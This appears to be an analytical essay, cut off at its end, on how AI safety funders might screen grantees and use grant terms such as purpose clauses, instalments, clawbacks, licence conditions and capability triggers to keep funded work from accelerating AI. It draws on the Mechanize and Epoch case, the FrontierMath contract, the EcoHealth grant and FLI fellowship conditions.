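In August 2026, Google was in talks to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* compared this with Google's earlier deal for the founders and technology of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, but pointed out that Mechanize would provide the machinery to train the models underneath such tools. Google completed the deal in September, and Mechanize's former chief executive, Besiroglu, joined Google DeepMind, according to Benzinga's *Google Boosts AI Coding Armory by Completing Mechanize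 AI Talent Deal* (2026).

A leading developer wanted what Mechanize had built, and the work was clearly meant to improve capabilities. When the company started, some people thought the outrage was excessive because ambitious AI startups usually fail, but that argument is now much weaker. It is still hard to say how much sooner any model arrived because of Mechanize's work, since Google could have bought training environments from another company or built more of its own. No one knows whether the three founders would have started a similar company if they had never worked at Epoch.

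### Did the founders betray their funders' trust?

Donors who were worried about AI paid for an organisation that gave its staff knowledge, contacts and a reputation, and three of the staff then used these to speed AI up. Critics object that people who accept substantial help from a cause owe it some loyalty for a while, even if the grant agreement doesn't mention acceleration. One critic compared the three to a lawyer who spends several years building a career at an environmental group and then takes a lucrative job with a logging company.

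A more practical version of the complaint is about future grants. A forecasting organisation benefits from hiring people who disagree about AI risk, since they can correct one another's biases. It also needs outsiders to share information freely. Both become harder if funders and colleagues suspect that a sceptic will use what they learn to start a capabilities company. This mostly harms other sceptics, who may now find it harder to get hired or funded even if they have no such plans.

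The founders' defenders reply that nobody hid anything. Barnett wrote that he had never taken money meant for slowing down AI and used it to speed AI up. The new company was separate and had its own investors. As far as he knew, the grant that supported his work at Epoch had never mentioned slowing AI down, and he thought it absurd that an employee should be permanently bound by the preferences of a past employer's donors. He also said Mechanize did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic found "meaningful" too vague to settle the matter, though who owned Epoch's benchmarks depends on the terms of its grants and contracts.

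The defenders can also point out that the funders received what they paid for. Sevilla noted that two widely read forecasts, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with both. Both forecasts predicted very powerful AI within a few years and treated the dangers as serious. Coefficient Giving has since agreed to the $68 million renewal for Epoch. It is unlikely to have done so if it thought that Epoch had deceived it, or that losing three people to Mechanize outweighed the value of the research.

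The defence seems convincing for Barnett. He was an employee who had made his opinions plain, and anyone deciding on a grant could have found them in an hour. It is less clear for a co-founder, because the answer depends on what Epoch's leaders told funders when they asked for money, and those conversations are not public. The critics do not seem to have produced evidence that anyone misled a funder.

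Honest statements can also go out of date. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. A donor could have relied on an accurate description of the leaders' views, and the leaders could have changed their minds before all the money was spent. The donor would then have reason to be unhappy, even though nobody had lied. Some commentators asked whether an organisation in that position should return unspent money, which depends partly on the grant agreement.

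Asking Epoch's staff how worried they were would have identified Barnett as a sceptic, but Open Philanthropy would still not have known what to do about it, because someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can be an excellent forecaster. It would have been more useful to ask whether any senior staff expected to work on capabilities within the next few years, and whether they would say so before they left. Open Philanthropy had the opposite experience with OpenAI. In 2017 it judged OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", and the company went on to lead the race it had hoped to make safer.

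### How well do attitudes predict behaviour?

For almost a century, psychologists have studied whether people's attitudes predict their behaviour, and for a time many thought they hardly did. In the early 1930s, a time of widespread prejudice, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. A 1969 review by Allan Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.3 and often close to zero.

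Later reviews were more encouraging. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, published in 1995, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behavior. If half of a group holds some attitude and half of the group later does the related thing, a correlation of 0.38 means that about 69% of those who hold the attitude will do it, and so will about 31% of those who don't. Predicting behavior from attitudes would then be much more accurate than guessing, but it would still be wrong about many people.

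The most important result for funders comes from eight studies, a small part of Kraus's data, that measured both a general attitude and an attitude to the specific behaviour the researchers wanted to predict. The specific attitude had a correlation of 0.54 with the behaviour, compared with only 0.13 for the general one. An applicant's answer to "Would you work on pre-training at a frontier AI company?" is therefore likely to predict whether they will take such a job much better than their answer to "How worried are you about AI?"

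Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín's 2006 meta-analysis, *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, covered 128 experimental conditions with about 4,600 participants and found an average correlation of around 0.5 between attitudes and later behaviour. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were easy to recall and stayed stable over time. They were easier to recall if people had direct experience of the subject or had often stated their opinion, and more stable if people felt confident and had based their opinion on information relevant to the behaviour.

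This suggests that a funder should give more weight to an opinion an applicant has defended for years than to one formed while filling in the application. But Glasman and Albarracín also found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when people had considered only one side of an issue. An applicant who has thought hard about both sides may therefore be less predictable than one who has read only the case for concern, and a funder that rewarded predictability would then favour the less thoughtful applicant.

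Stated plans are also an imperfect guide. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had successfully changed people's intentions. Their 2006 article, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, reports that intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. Their 2016 article, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimates that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Many of the behaviours studied are ones like exercise, which people fail to do because they forget or find it difficult. An applicant who intends to stay out of capabilities work may instead be tempted by a company offering several times the salary.

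All these figures are probably too optimistic for grantmaking. Most of the studies followed ordinary behaviour over a fairly short time, while a funder wants to predict career decisions several years ahead. The participants also had little reason to hide their opinions. Grant applicants know what an AI safety funder hopes to hear, and they can prepare an answer once a screening question becomes known.

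### How often do people in the field change their views?

No funder appears to have published how many of its grantees changed their minds about AI risk. The closest evidence, from surveys and forecasting studies, is mixed.

Arguments alone seem to change people's views little over a couple of months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent about two months reading, debating and trying to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. If this is typical, an applicant is unlikely to switch sides between the interview and the first payment.

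Over a longer period, new technology can change opinions faster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also from 2024, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Researchers in a similar survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT's release, had given even odds for 2060. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% both times. The two surveys had mostly different respondents, so we can't tell whether individual researchers changed their minds in opposite directions and left the median the same.

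During the argument about Mechanize, two participants described their views shifting in opposite directions. One said that he was becoming more sceptical of AI risk, as Sevilla had. The other said that the latest models had convinced him that making AI safe would be harder than he had hoped. These are only anecdotes, but a funder could easily collect better evidence by asking its grantees the same few questions about their views and career plans every year. After five years it would know how often views change and whether a change tends to come before a move into capabilities work.

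### What a screen would cost

Even a screen that works fairly well can do more harm than good if harmful grants are rare. The following numbers are invented.

1. A funder considers 1,000 grants. If it made them all, 30 would lead to acceleration and 970 would not.
2. Its screen catches 60% of the harmful grants, so it stops 18 and misses 12.
3. The screen also wrongly rejects 10% of the other 970, which means that it loses 97 good grants.
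4. The funder has rejected 115 grants in total, and only 16% of them would have been harmful.

The screen stops 18 harmful grants but also blocks 97 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if one harmful grant does more damage than about 5.4 good grants (97 / 18) do good.

The break-even figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all grants that would lead to acceleration. The figure is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*sb*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of harmful grants that the screen catches, and *f* is the share of good grants that it wrongly rejects. The table keeps *s* at 60% and *f* at 10%.

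| Harmful grants per 1,000 | Harmful grants stopped | Good grants lost | Share of rejected grants that were harmful | Break-even: good grants per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% | 16.5 |
| 30 | 18 | 97 | 16% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 0.7 |

A funder that mainly supports policy research is probably near the top of this table. One that trains people to build large models, or invests in AI companies, may be much further down. The same questions could make sense for one of a foundation's programmes and be wasteful for another. The true base rates are unknown.

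The example also assumes a more accurate screen than these correlations support. Suppose that an applicant's attitude and tendency to speed up AI both follow a bell curve, that 3% of grants are harmful, and that the funder wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. With Kraus's average correlation of 0.38, the screen would catch only about a third of the harmful grants, and the break-even figure would rise from 5.4 to about 9.5. A general question, with a correlation of 0.13, would catch about one in six and raise the figure to about 20. A specific question, with a correlation of 0.54, would catch half and raise it to about 6.5. To catch 60%, the screen would need a correlation of a little over 0.6, which is higher than any of these averages. The results would be worse if applicants slanted their answers.

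Some funders would still accept these odds. If a harmful grant can help create a company like Mechanize, and if faster AI is as dangerous as many safety funders believe, the harm from one such grant might outweigh the good from 20 ordinary research grants. Someone who thinks faster AI is beneficial would count only the loss of the ordinary grants, because they would see no harm to prevent.

Two other corrections have opposite effects. A funder that rejects a good applicant can give the money to the next one in line, so it loses only the difference in how much good the two would do. If the next applicant would do 80% as much good, the break-even figure in the main example falls from 5.4 to about 1.1. But a grant that leads to acceleration may also produce useful work, as Epoch's grants did, and a funder that rejects it loses that work too. Screening also narrows the range of opinions among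 grantees, a loss that a simple count of grants leaves out.

The funder can improve the result by looking more closely at the applicants the screen flags instead of rejecting them all. Suppose it calls the referees of the 115 flagged applicants and interviews the applicants again. If this clears 80% of the good ones and still stops 15 of the 18 harmful grants, the funder loses about 19 good grants instead of 97, and the break-even figure drops to 1.3. These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the second look produces new information. Asking the same general question about AI risk again would mostly produce the same answers.

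## Can a grant agreement restrict how the money and the results are used?

A funder that can't predict what an applicant will do can still write limits into the grant agreement. These limits work fairly well for money, because the funder can check receipts, hold back payments and ask for unspent funds back. They work much less well for results, which people can copy, remember and build on after the grant ends.

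None of the three public sets of grant terms considered here has a rule against advancing AI capabilities. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) sets conditions for grants that typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000. The UK's science ministry, DSIT, has published its standard agreement for the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute runs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research in many fields, including AI safety, sets out its terms in the *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024).

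| Clause | Foresight Institute | DSIT | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Agreed project plan and itemised budget | Only the funded activities, which the grantee may not change | Only the project activities; changes need written agreement |
| Payment | Usually one lump sum | Instalments after the work, against deliverables | Monthly or quarterly, after the work |
| Reports | Twice a year | Monthly | Quarterly, plus visits |
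| Publication | Grantee can ask for confidentiality | Grantee must credit the programme | Normally 30 days' notice to ARIA |
| Ownership of results | No term | Grantee owns them; DSIT gets a licence | Grantee owns them and should try to commercialise them |
| Unspent money | No term | Back within 30 days of a request | Back within 30 days of a request |

### A stated purpose

A purpose clause stops the most obvious misuse. If a grant pays for research on detecting deception in language models, the grantee can't spend it on chips for an unrelated product. Deciding how precisely to describe the work is difficult. In its drafting notes, ARIA asks for a description detailed enough to check whether the money is going to the stated purpose, but flexible enough to leave the recipient some freedom.

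An AI safety grant to "study deception in language models" would let the grantee train a more capable model in order to study it. Narrowing the purpose to "run these six experiments on this existing model" would prevent that, but a researcher who found after a month that the experiments were misconceived would need permission to do something better. A funder can get most of the benefit by keeping the purpose fairly broad and excluding a few activities, such as training a new general-purpose model. The purpose clause still restricts only how the grantee uses the money, so work within it can produce a method that developers want.

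The purpose of a general support grant is as broad as the organisation's mission. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, and about 93% of it has no narrower purpose. The exceptions are $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good. It accepts projects that speed up or slow down AI if their main purpose is to improve public understanding, so a clause that held it to this mission would rule out very little.

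Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. A funder that objects to this has to write a separate rule about how grantees invest their reserves, because a purpose clause normally covers only spending.

### Why a restricted grant can still pay for excluded work

Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. Suppose an organisation has $1 million of its own and plans to spend $600,000 on safety research and $400,000 on building training environments for AI developers. A funder then gives it $300,000 for safety research only.

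The organisation spends the grant as agreed, but moves $300,000 of its own money from safety research to training environments. It still spends $600,000 on safety research, and now spends $700,000 on environments. The grant has in effect paid for the work its terms excluded.

A grant can free up only as much money as the organisation would have spent on the permitted work anyway. If the grant in the example were $900,000, the organisation could free up at most $600,000, and it would have to spend at least $300,000 more on safety research than it had planned. If it had no other income, it could free up nothing. So restrictions work best for a new project at a small organisation with one funder, and worst at a large organisation that already does plenty of the permitted work.

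Organisations don't always move money when they can. Economists who study grants to local governments often find that more of the money stays where it was sent than simple theory predicts, a pattern called the flypaper effect. An AI safety nonprofit might behave the same way, since it can't quickly turn its safety researchers into product engineers.

DSIT tries to keep its money separate with a grant agreement that forbids grantees to use it to subsidise other research or economic activities. Grantees must also declare any other contribution to the same project, and DSIT can refuse the contribution. The organisation in the example would probably still comply, because the $300,000 it moved was its own.

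To prevent the shift, a funder could require the grantee to keep up its own spending on safety research. It could also extend the exclusion to the whole organisation, so that no part of it may build training environments during the grant. A small nonprofit might agree to that, but a university could hardly promise it for its other departments.

### Did grants to Epoch pay for early work on Mechanize?

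Three former Epoch staff founded the company Mechanize. In an online discussion, one commentator suggested that Open Philanthropy had basically funded it. Another objected that this sounded as if Open Philanthropy had chosen to back the company. The first agreed to correct the statement and conceded that it was too strong to say the founders had definitely built Mechanize while they worked at Epoch.

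The commentator still thought it very likely that Open Philanthropy's money had supported early work on the company by paying the founders' salaries. The commentator based this on a social media post claiming that the founders had worked on closely related things at Epoch, and on their published discussions of job automation. The commentator found no sign that the founders had started to build anything like Mechanize's products at Epoch, such as a benchmark of office work.

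On this evidence, the weaker claim is plausible but unproven. Research on the economics of automation was part of Epoch's mission, so a general support grant could fund it without violating any purpose clause. If the founders also planned a company during working hours, they may have breached their duties to Epoch, but Epoch would not necessarily have breached its grant agreement.

The amount would probably also have been small. If two employees, each earning $200,000 a year, had spent a fifth of their time on such plans for three months, that work would have accounted for $20,000 of their salaries. Recovering this sum would hardly have hindered the company.

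The founders' knowledge from Epoch was surely worth much more to them than $20,000, and grant agreements rarely restrict the use of knowledge. Both DSIT and ARIA expressly allow a grantee to use techniques, ideas and know-how from the project in its normal business, as long as it respects the funder's confidential information and intellectual property. This is sensible for most research, since researchers can't be expected to forget what they learn. But it also allows a grantee to study how models fail and then use the same skills to build better ones.

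### Instalments and reports

Paying in instalments gives a funder regular chances to stop funding a project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund makes grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and pays them monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on its milestones. It considers an advance only in exceptional cases. The Foresight Institute usually pays the whole grant at once, but for large projects over several years it may make later payments depend on "using the grant funds wisely and achieving milestones".

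Milestones usually measure progress, which is a poor guide to whether a project is advancing capabilities. A team that finds an unexpectedly good way to train models may meet every milestone early. A funder can therefore schedule a decision about the project's direction, for instance after the first small experiments and before the grantee tries the method on a large model.

ARIA already uses decisions of this kind elsewhere. Its *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (2025) is a £1,035,718 grant to an Australian university for research on making clouds reflect more sunlight. The agreement sets "go/no-go" milestones at which ARIA can end the grant at its sole discretion. This suits research whose dangers are hard to specify in advance. But grantees can't tell what would lead ARIA to stop the funding, and may avoid hiring people they would have to dismiss if it did.

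Payment in arrears also burdens the grantee, which has to pay salaries and computing bills before the funder reimburses it. Universities can do this easily, but a new organisation with no reserves may need another donor to lend it the money.

Reports help the funder decide whether to use its power to stop a grant. Besides getting written reports, ARIA can send staff to visit the grantee's premises, and the grantee must say promptly if a named key researcher leaves or can no longer take part. The grantee then has 60 days to propose a successor or a transfer of the grant to another organisation, and ARIA can end the grant if it dislikes the proposal. This helps protect a grant that depends on one person's judgement from a sudden change of direction.

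The UK agreements also require grantees to report a change of control, such as a merger or the sale of more than half of the voting shares. DSIT can treat the change as a default if it would seriously harm the project or raise national security concerns. A takeover by a frontier AI company would therefore prompt discussion of the grant. But the clause would not apply if a nonprofit kept its board but decided to sell training data.

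Most reporting terms concern spending, progress and benefits to the funder's country. A funder worried about acceleration would also want to know whether the project has made any model noticeably more capable, whether the grantee has taken on a frontier AI company as a client, and whether anyone on the project plans to start a company. Answering these questions twice a year would take a few minutes each time, and a funder could act on a false answer more easily than on a vague disappointment with what the organisation had become. The funder would still depend on the grantee to notice these developments and admit them.

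### Getting money back

A return-of-funds clause is most useful when a grantee still has a lot of money left. Suppose a funder grants $3 million over three years, and the organisation spends it evenly and turns to capabilities work after 14 months. By then it has spent about $1.17 million.

| Payment schedule | Paid by month 14 | Unspent and in the grantee's account |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | $3 million | $1.83 million |
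| At the start of each year | $2 million | $0.83 million |
| Monthly, after the work | About $1.17 million | Nothing |

A funder that pays monthly can stop paying instead of trying to recover money. If it pays the whole grant at the start, recovering the money requires a clear clause and a grantee that still has the money and is willing to return it.

Recovering money that the grantee has already spent is a stronger remedy. If a grantee defaults, DSIT can demand any or all of the grant back, even if the grantee has spent it. ARIA can reclaim unspent money, but it can reclaim the whole grant only in narrow cases, such as bribery, fraud or an unlawful subsidy. A harsh clause may deter misconduct, but it can also bankrupt a small organisation over an honest disagreement about what the project allowed, so funders may be reluctant to use it.

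These clauses work only if the agreement defines what counts as a change of direction. When private foundations fund organisations that aren't public charities, US tax rules require them to get the grantee's promise to repay misused money. But the promise covers money spent outside the grant's purpose, so it is weak if the purpose is broad. A funder could instead list specific events, such as the grantee starting to sell training data to a frontier AI company, and require the grantee to return any money still unspent when one of them happens.

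### Review before publication

A funder that can delay or block publication can wait for a project's results and still act before every developer has them. When it screens proposals, it has to forecast what the project will find.

ARIA has a partial version of such a clause. Grantees must tell it about a planned publication 30 days ahead where practicable, and at least 48 hours ahead otherwise. The notice is meant for discussing whether to file a patent first, and it gives ARIA no right to block the paper. A funder could use the same 30 days to ask whether a paper needs to include the full training code, or whether the grantee could share some details only with other safety researchers.

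Many public funders instead push grantees to share their results. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, recipients in that programme own their results but must make every reasonable effort to spread the knowledge to the public, and must release any software under an open-source licence. The projects studied how society could withstand risks from AI, so openness was probably the right choice. But if a project developed a new training method, the same conditions would forbid the caution about publishing that a funder worried about acceleration would want.

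A funder would find it hard to get universities to accept a right to block publication, because their researchers need papers for their careers. In the United States, export rules also exempt research that a university is free to publish, and the university can lose that exemption by accepting a sponsor's veto. Universities would agree much more easily to a short delay in which the funder can give advice. Withholding results also hurts safety, because other researchers can't check or build on work they never see.

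### Who owns the results?

The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, was largely about ownership. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the problems.

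Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores. But it could not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and critics asked why Epoch had not got the promise in writing.

The arrangement became public late. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that contributors had not known about the funding and that most had expected the questions and answers to stay private. Fortune (2025) reported that Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director,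 apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. According to Epoch, however, the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

The FrontierMath case shows that restrictions on results can be quite effective, but here they favoured an AI developer. OpenAI paid for a specific product and obtained ownership, access and control over disclosure. Open Philanthropy was funding much of Epoch's general budget at the time, but general support does not by itself give a funder any say over what an organisation sells.

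A funder in that position could require a grantee to disclose any contract that gives a frontier AI company ownership of a benchmark or privileged access to it, and could also require its own approval of such contracts. The disclosure rule seems clearly worthwhile, but a veto is harder to judge. Epoch had approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and if nobody else would pay, a veto might have meant a smaller benchmark or none.

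Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data, and its *Funders* page shows that AI companies are still clients. For 2026, the page lists an evaluation of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. It also lists an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related set of open problems, both for OpenAI. AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, is a client for 2025–26. Earlier clients include xAI, Anthropic, the software company Blitzy and the investor Sequoia Capital Global Equities.

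Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't unintentionally subsidise its clients, and to put any profit into its mission, mainly public research. If it succeeds, its clients help pay for that research, which is the reverse of the problem with fungible grants. But a fair price doesn't limit what a developer can learn from the work.

### Licence conditions

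A funder can also control some uses of results without owning them. Under the Gates Foundation's "global access" terms, for example, grantees promise to promptly and widely share what they learn, and to make the products of the grant available at an affordable price to the people most in need in developing countries.

The grantee normally keeps ownership of a vaccine or drug. The standard agreement backs up the promise by giving the foundation a permanent, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. The licence covers the new product and any older technology needed to use it, and must survive if the grantee sells the rights. If a company loses interest in a vaccine for poor countries, the foundation can therefore license another manufacturer to make it.

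A funder worried about acceleration has the opposite aim, which is to keep results away from some users. A non-exclusive licence would not help, because the grantee could still license the same results to a frontier AI company. The funder needs the grantee to promise not to do so. Like the Gates terms, the agreement can also cover the older technology that makes the results useful and bind later owners. ARIA already requires grantees that transfer their results to pass on ARIA's conditions.

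A grant agreement for a benchmark might let anyone test models on the problems but forbid using them to train models or design training tasks. Anyone who received the problems would have to accept the same terms. This would have improved on a verbal promise from OpenAI. Violations would be hard to detect, though, since outsiders usually can't see what a company trained on. The condition also wouldn't stop an engineer from writing similar problems.

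Under ARIA's usual terms, grantees should try to commercialise their results where possible. They must give inventors who want to use the results a chance to negotiate for the rights before turning to companies in which no project participant has a stake. If the rights go to a new company, the grantee itself can take no more than 10% of the shares in exchange, which leaves more for the founders and investors. These terms suit an agency that wants more British start-ups, but they would make it easier for a safety project to turn into a capabilities company.

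ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £18 million of the programme's £59 million to a single UK nonprofit that would use frontier AI techniques to build systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. For-profit companies could not apply, and neither could universities that wanted to host the work directly. Staff would have worked in a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of specific ideas for algorithms. A board would have judged whether releasing any models, code or other results served humanity.

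Applicants also had to explain how they would keep the intellectual property tied to the mission if the organisation restructured, created a spin-off or licensed its work exclusively to someone else. ARIA set no standard rule and asked applicants to propose their own terms. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists this part of the programme as cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot", so the design remains untested, and it would have been far too expensive for an ordinary research grant.

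### A duty to stop: the EcoHealth case

A trigger clause requires the grantee to stop work and notify the funder if a specified event occurs. The best-documented example in research funding comes from virology. In 2014, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there made hybrid viruses by taking the spike protein, which a coronavirus uses to enter cells, from one bat coronavirus and putting it into the backbone of another.

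In 2016, NIH staff asked whether this work fell under a US funding pause for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth argued that it did not and proposed a safeguard, which NIH made a condition of the grant that July. If any hybrid's growth exceeded that of the original backbone strain by more than one log (a factor of ten), EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with these viruses and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

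The clause did not specify how to measure growth, although it otherwise looked well drafted, with a number, a comparison, an action and a list of people to inform.

In a later experiment, researchers infected mice that carried the human version of the receptor these viruses use. In the first few days, mice infected with some of the hybrids had well over ten times as much viral genetic material in their lungs as mice infected with the original strain. EcoHealth did not treat this as a trigger. It said the test had counted copies of the genome, not infectious virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. It also pointed out that it had included the results in its April 2018 annual report and that NIH staff had not objected.

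But in October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report the finding "right away", as the grant required. By then NIH had received EcoHealth's fifth annual report, nearly two years late. EcoHealth blamed NIH's online system for the delay. NIH also asked for the original laboratory notebooks, but the Wuhan institute never supplied them.

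EcoHealth's defence is partly reasonable, because counting genomes and measuring infectious virus are different tests, and a grantee can fairly ask which one its funder meant. But under a duty to stop and notify, the grantee is supposed to raise such doubts with the funder at once. If EcoHealth had sent NIH the early readings with its explanation, the two could have settled the matter within weeks. NIH also deserves some blame, since it had the 2018 report and did not act on it. In January 2023, the inspector general of the US health department, which oversees NIH, concluded that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively.

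The department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024, about six years after the annual report that contained the mouse data. Its reasons included the late report, the missing notebooks and evidence that growth may have passed the threshold. In January 2025, it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. These penalties came far too late to serve the clause's purpose, which was to stop experiments immediately.

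A May 2025 presidential order required US agencies to put tougher enforcement terms into grants and contracts for life science research. Recipients must agree that compliance with the order is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to pursue them for false claims. They must also certify that they don't take part in or fund certain dangerous research abroad. A researcher's violation can count against their employer, and violators can immediately lose current funding and be barred from new life science grants for up to five years.

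These terms give institutions a strong reason to supervise their researchers, but they don't remove the ambiguity that caused the dispute over the mice. Heavy penalties could also make a grantee less willing to report a doubtful result, so a funder that wants early warnings might do better to promise that prompt notification won't in itself count as a breach.

### What an AI trigger would have to measure

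An AI version of the clause would need a measure of capability gain, most naturally a comparison of the same model with and without the grantee's method. Gains from the project would then trigger the clause, but general progress in the field would not.

One possible measure is how much computing power a method saves, since developers can use the savings to train more capable models. Suppose the original training procedure needs 1,000 hours on a certain chip to reach a given score on a set of general tasks, and the new method needs 400. The new method is 2.5 times as efficient, so it would exceed a threshold of 2. A separate threshold could cover methods that raise the highest score a model can reach.

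The agreement would have to settle the details that NIH left open:

- which tasks count, and whether the grantee may tune its method on them
- whether the model gets one attempt at each task or several, and which tools it may use
- at what point in training the grantee takes the measurement
- who runs the test, and how often
- what has to stop, and who hears about it

The threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose a model solves about half of a set of 100 tasks, and the method makes no difference. If the errors in the two test runs are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A trigger set at a gain of 5 points would go off by chance about 24% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points and the false alarm rate to just over 1%. Many small grants couldn't pay for tests that large, so their funders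 would have to accept more false alarms or set a higher threshold.

Grantees should also have to run the test on fixed dates. If the duty applied only when someone noticed a gain, a researcher could avoid it by not looking. For a large grant, the funder might pay an outside evaluator to run the test.

Once the trigger is met, the grantee should pause further training with the method and keep the code, weights and written details within the team until the funder replies. The agreement needs a deadline for that reply, perhaps two weeks, or a slow funder could hold up harmless research for months. The funder could then allow the work to continue, agree on limits to publication or end the grant. The researchers would still know the method during a pause, and the pause would come too late if they had already described it to colleagues elsewhere.

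A numerical trigger suits projects that train or modify models. It would not have applied to FrontierMath, since making a benchmark does not change any model, and it would not apply to an employee's decision to start a company. For these cases, a funder can use events as triggers, such as a frontier AI company's request for exclusive access or a decision by senior staff to found a business in the same field. Events are easier to identify than capability gains, and even a small funder could require grantees to report them.

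## Can a grant bind people after it ends?

Fellowships and training grants pay for skills that people mostly use after the funding ends, often for an employer the funder did not choose. A funder worried about accelerating AI capabilities can ask recipients for a promise about their next job, and the Future of Life Institute asks for an unusually demanding one.

### The Buterin Fellowships

The Vitalik Buterin Fellowships support research on AI existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* offers doctoral fellows tuition and fees for five years, $10,000 for research expenses and, at universities in the US, UK and Canada, $40,000 a year to live on. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* offers $80,000 a year and has the same condition on later jobs.

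The condition concerns companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) or superintelligence and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". The clause lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Fellows agree to donate half of their gross pay every month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship. The donations go to a charity that both the fellow and the institute accept.

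Jobs on safety teams count too, because the institute considers such a move "a net negative for humanity" whatever team the fellow joins. The institute says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A researcher with shares in an AI company could lose a lot of money if a government slowed AI down, and might therefore be reluctant to recommend a slowdown.

The donation reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, since a fellow who gives away half of $2 million in shares still has $1 million at stake. People also disagree about how much owning shares damages a researcher's credibility. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about a move from a funder to an AI company, thought it mattered most for people whose future role might require them to be visibly free of conflicts. Another pointed out that a warning about AI can be more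 convincing when it comes from someone who stands to lose money by giving it.

There are other reasons to include safety teams. Their work can make a company's products more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and their presence may reassure customers and recruits. But the companies will probably release powerful models whether or not a particular fellow joins, and somebody has to check those models for dangerous behaviour before release. Anyone who thinks safety staff do this well would see the clause as charging people for doing the work the fellowship trained them to do.

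The institute probably introduced the clause between late 2023 and late 2025. *Apply*, a 2023 post by people in the programme, lists conditions including an adviser's support, a yearly progress report of about a page and attendance at workshops, but doesn't mention a donation. *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, mmfli's announcement of the same round, doesn't mention one either. The clause does appear in a copy of the call that closed in November 2025, reproduced in *FLI AI Safety Grants* by Granted AI, a grant search company. The clause seems to have attracted little public discussion, so it is hard to say how fellows regard it.

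It is also too early to know whether the clause changes anyone's career. A student who began a five-year fellowship in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031 and, from 2033, could join any company without having to donate. By then the five named companies may have merged, changed their policies or lost their lead.

The Future of Life Institute will not accept applications for any of its fellowships in autumn 2026, while it reviews the programme's direction. Its notice does not mention the donation clause. The pause also covers the institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which pay the same stipend but list no donation clause, so a governance fellow could apparently join OpenAI's policy team and keep the whole salary.

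### What the wording leaves open

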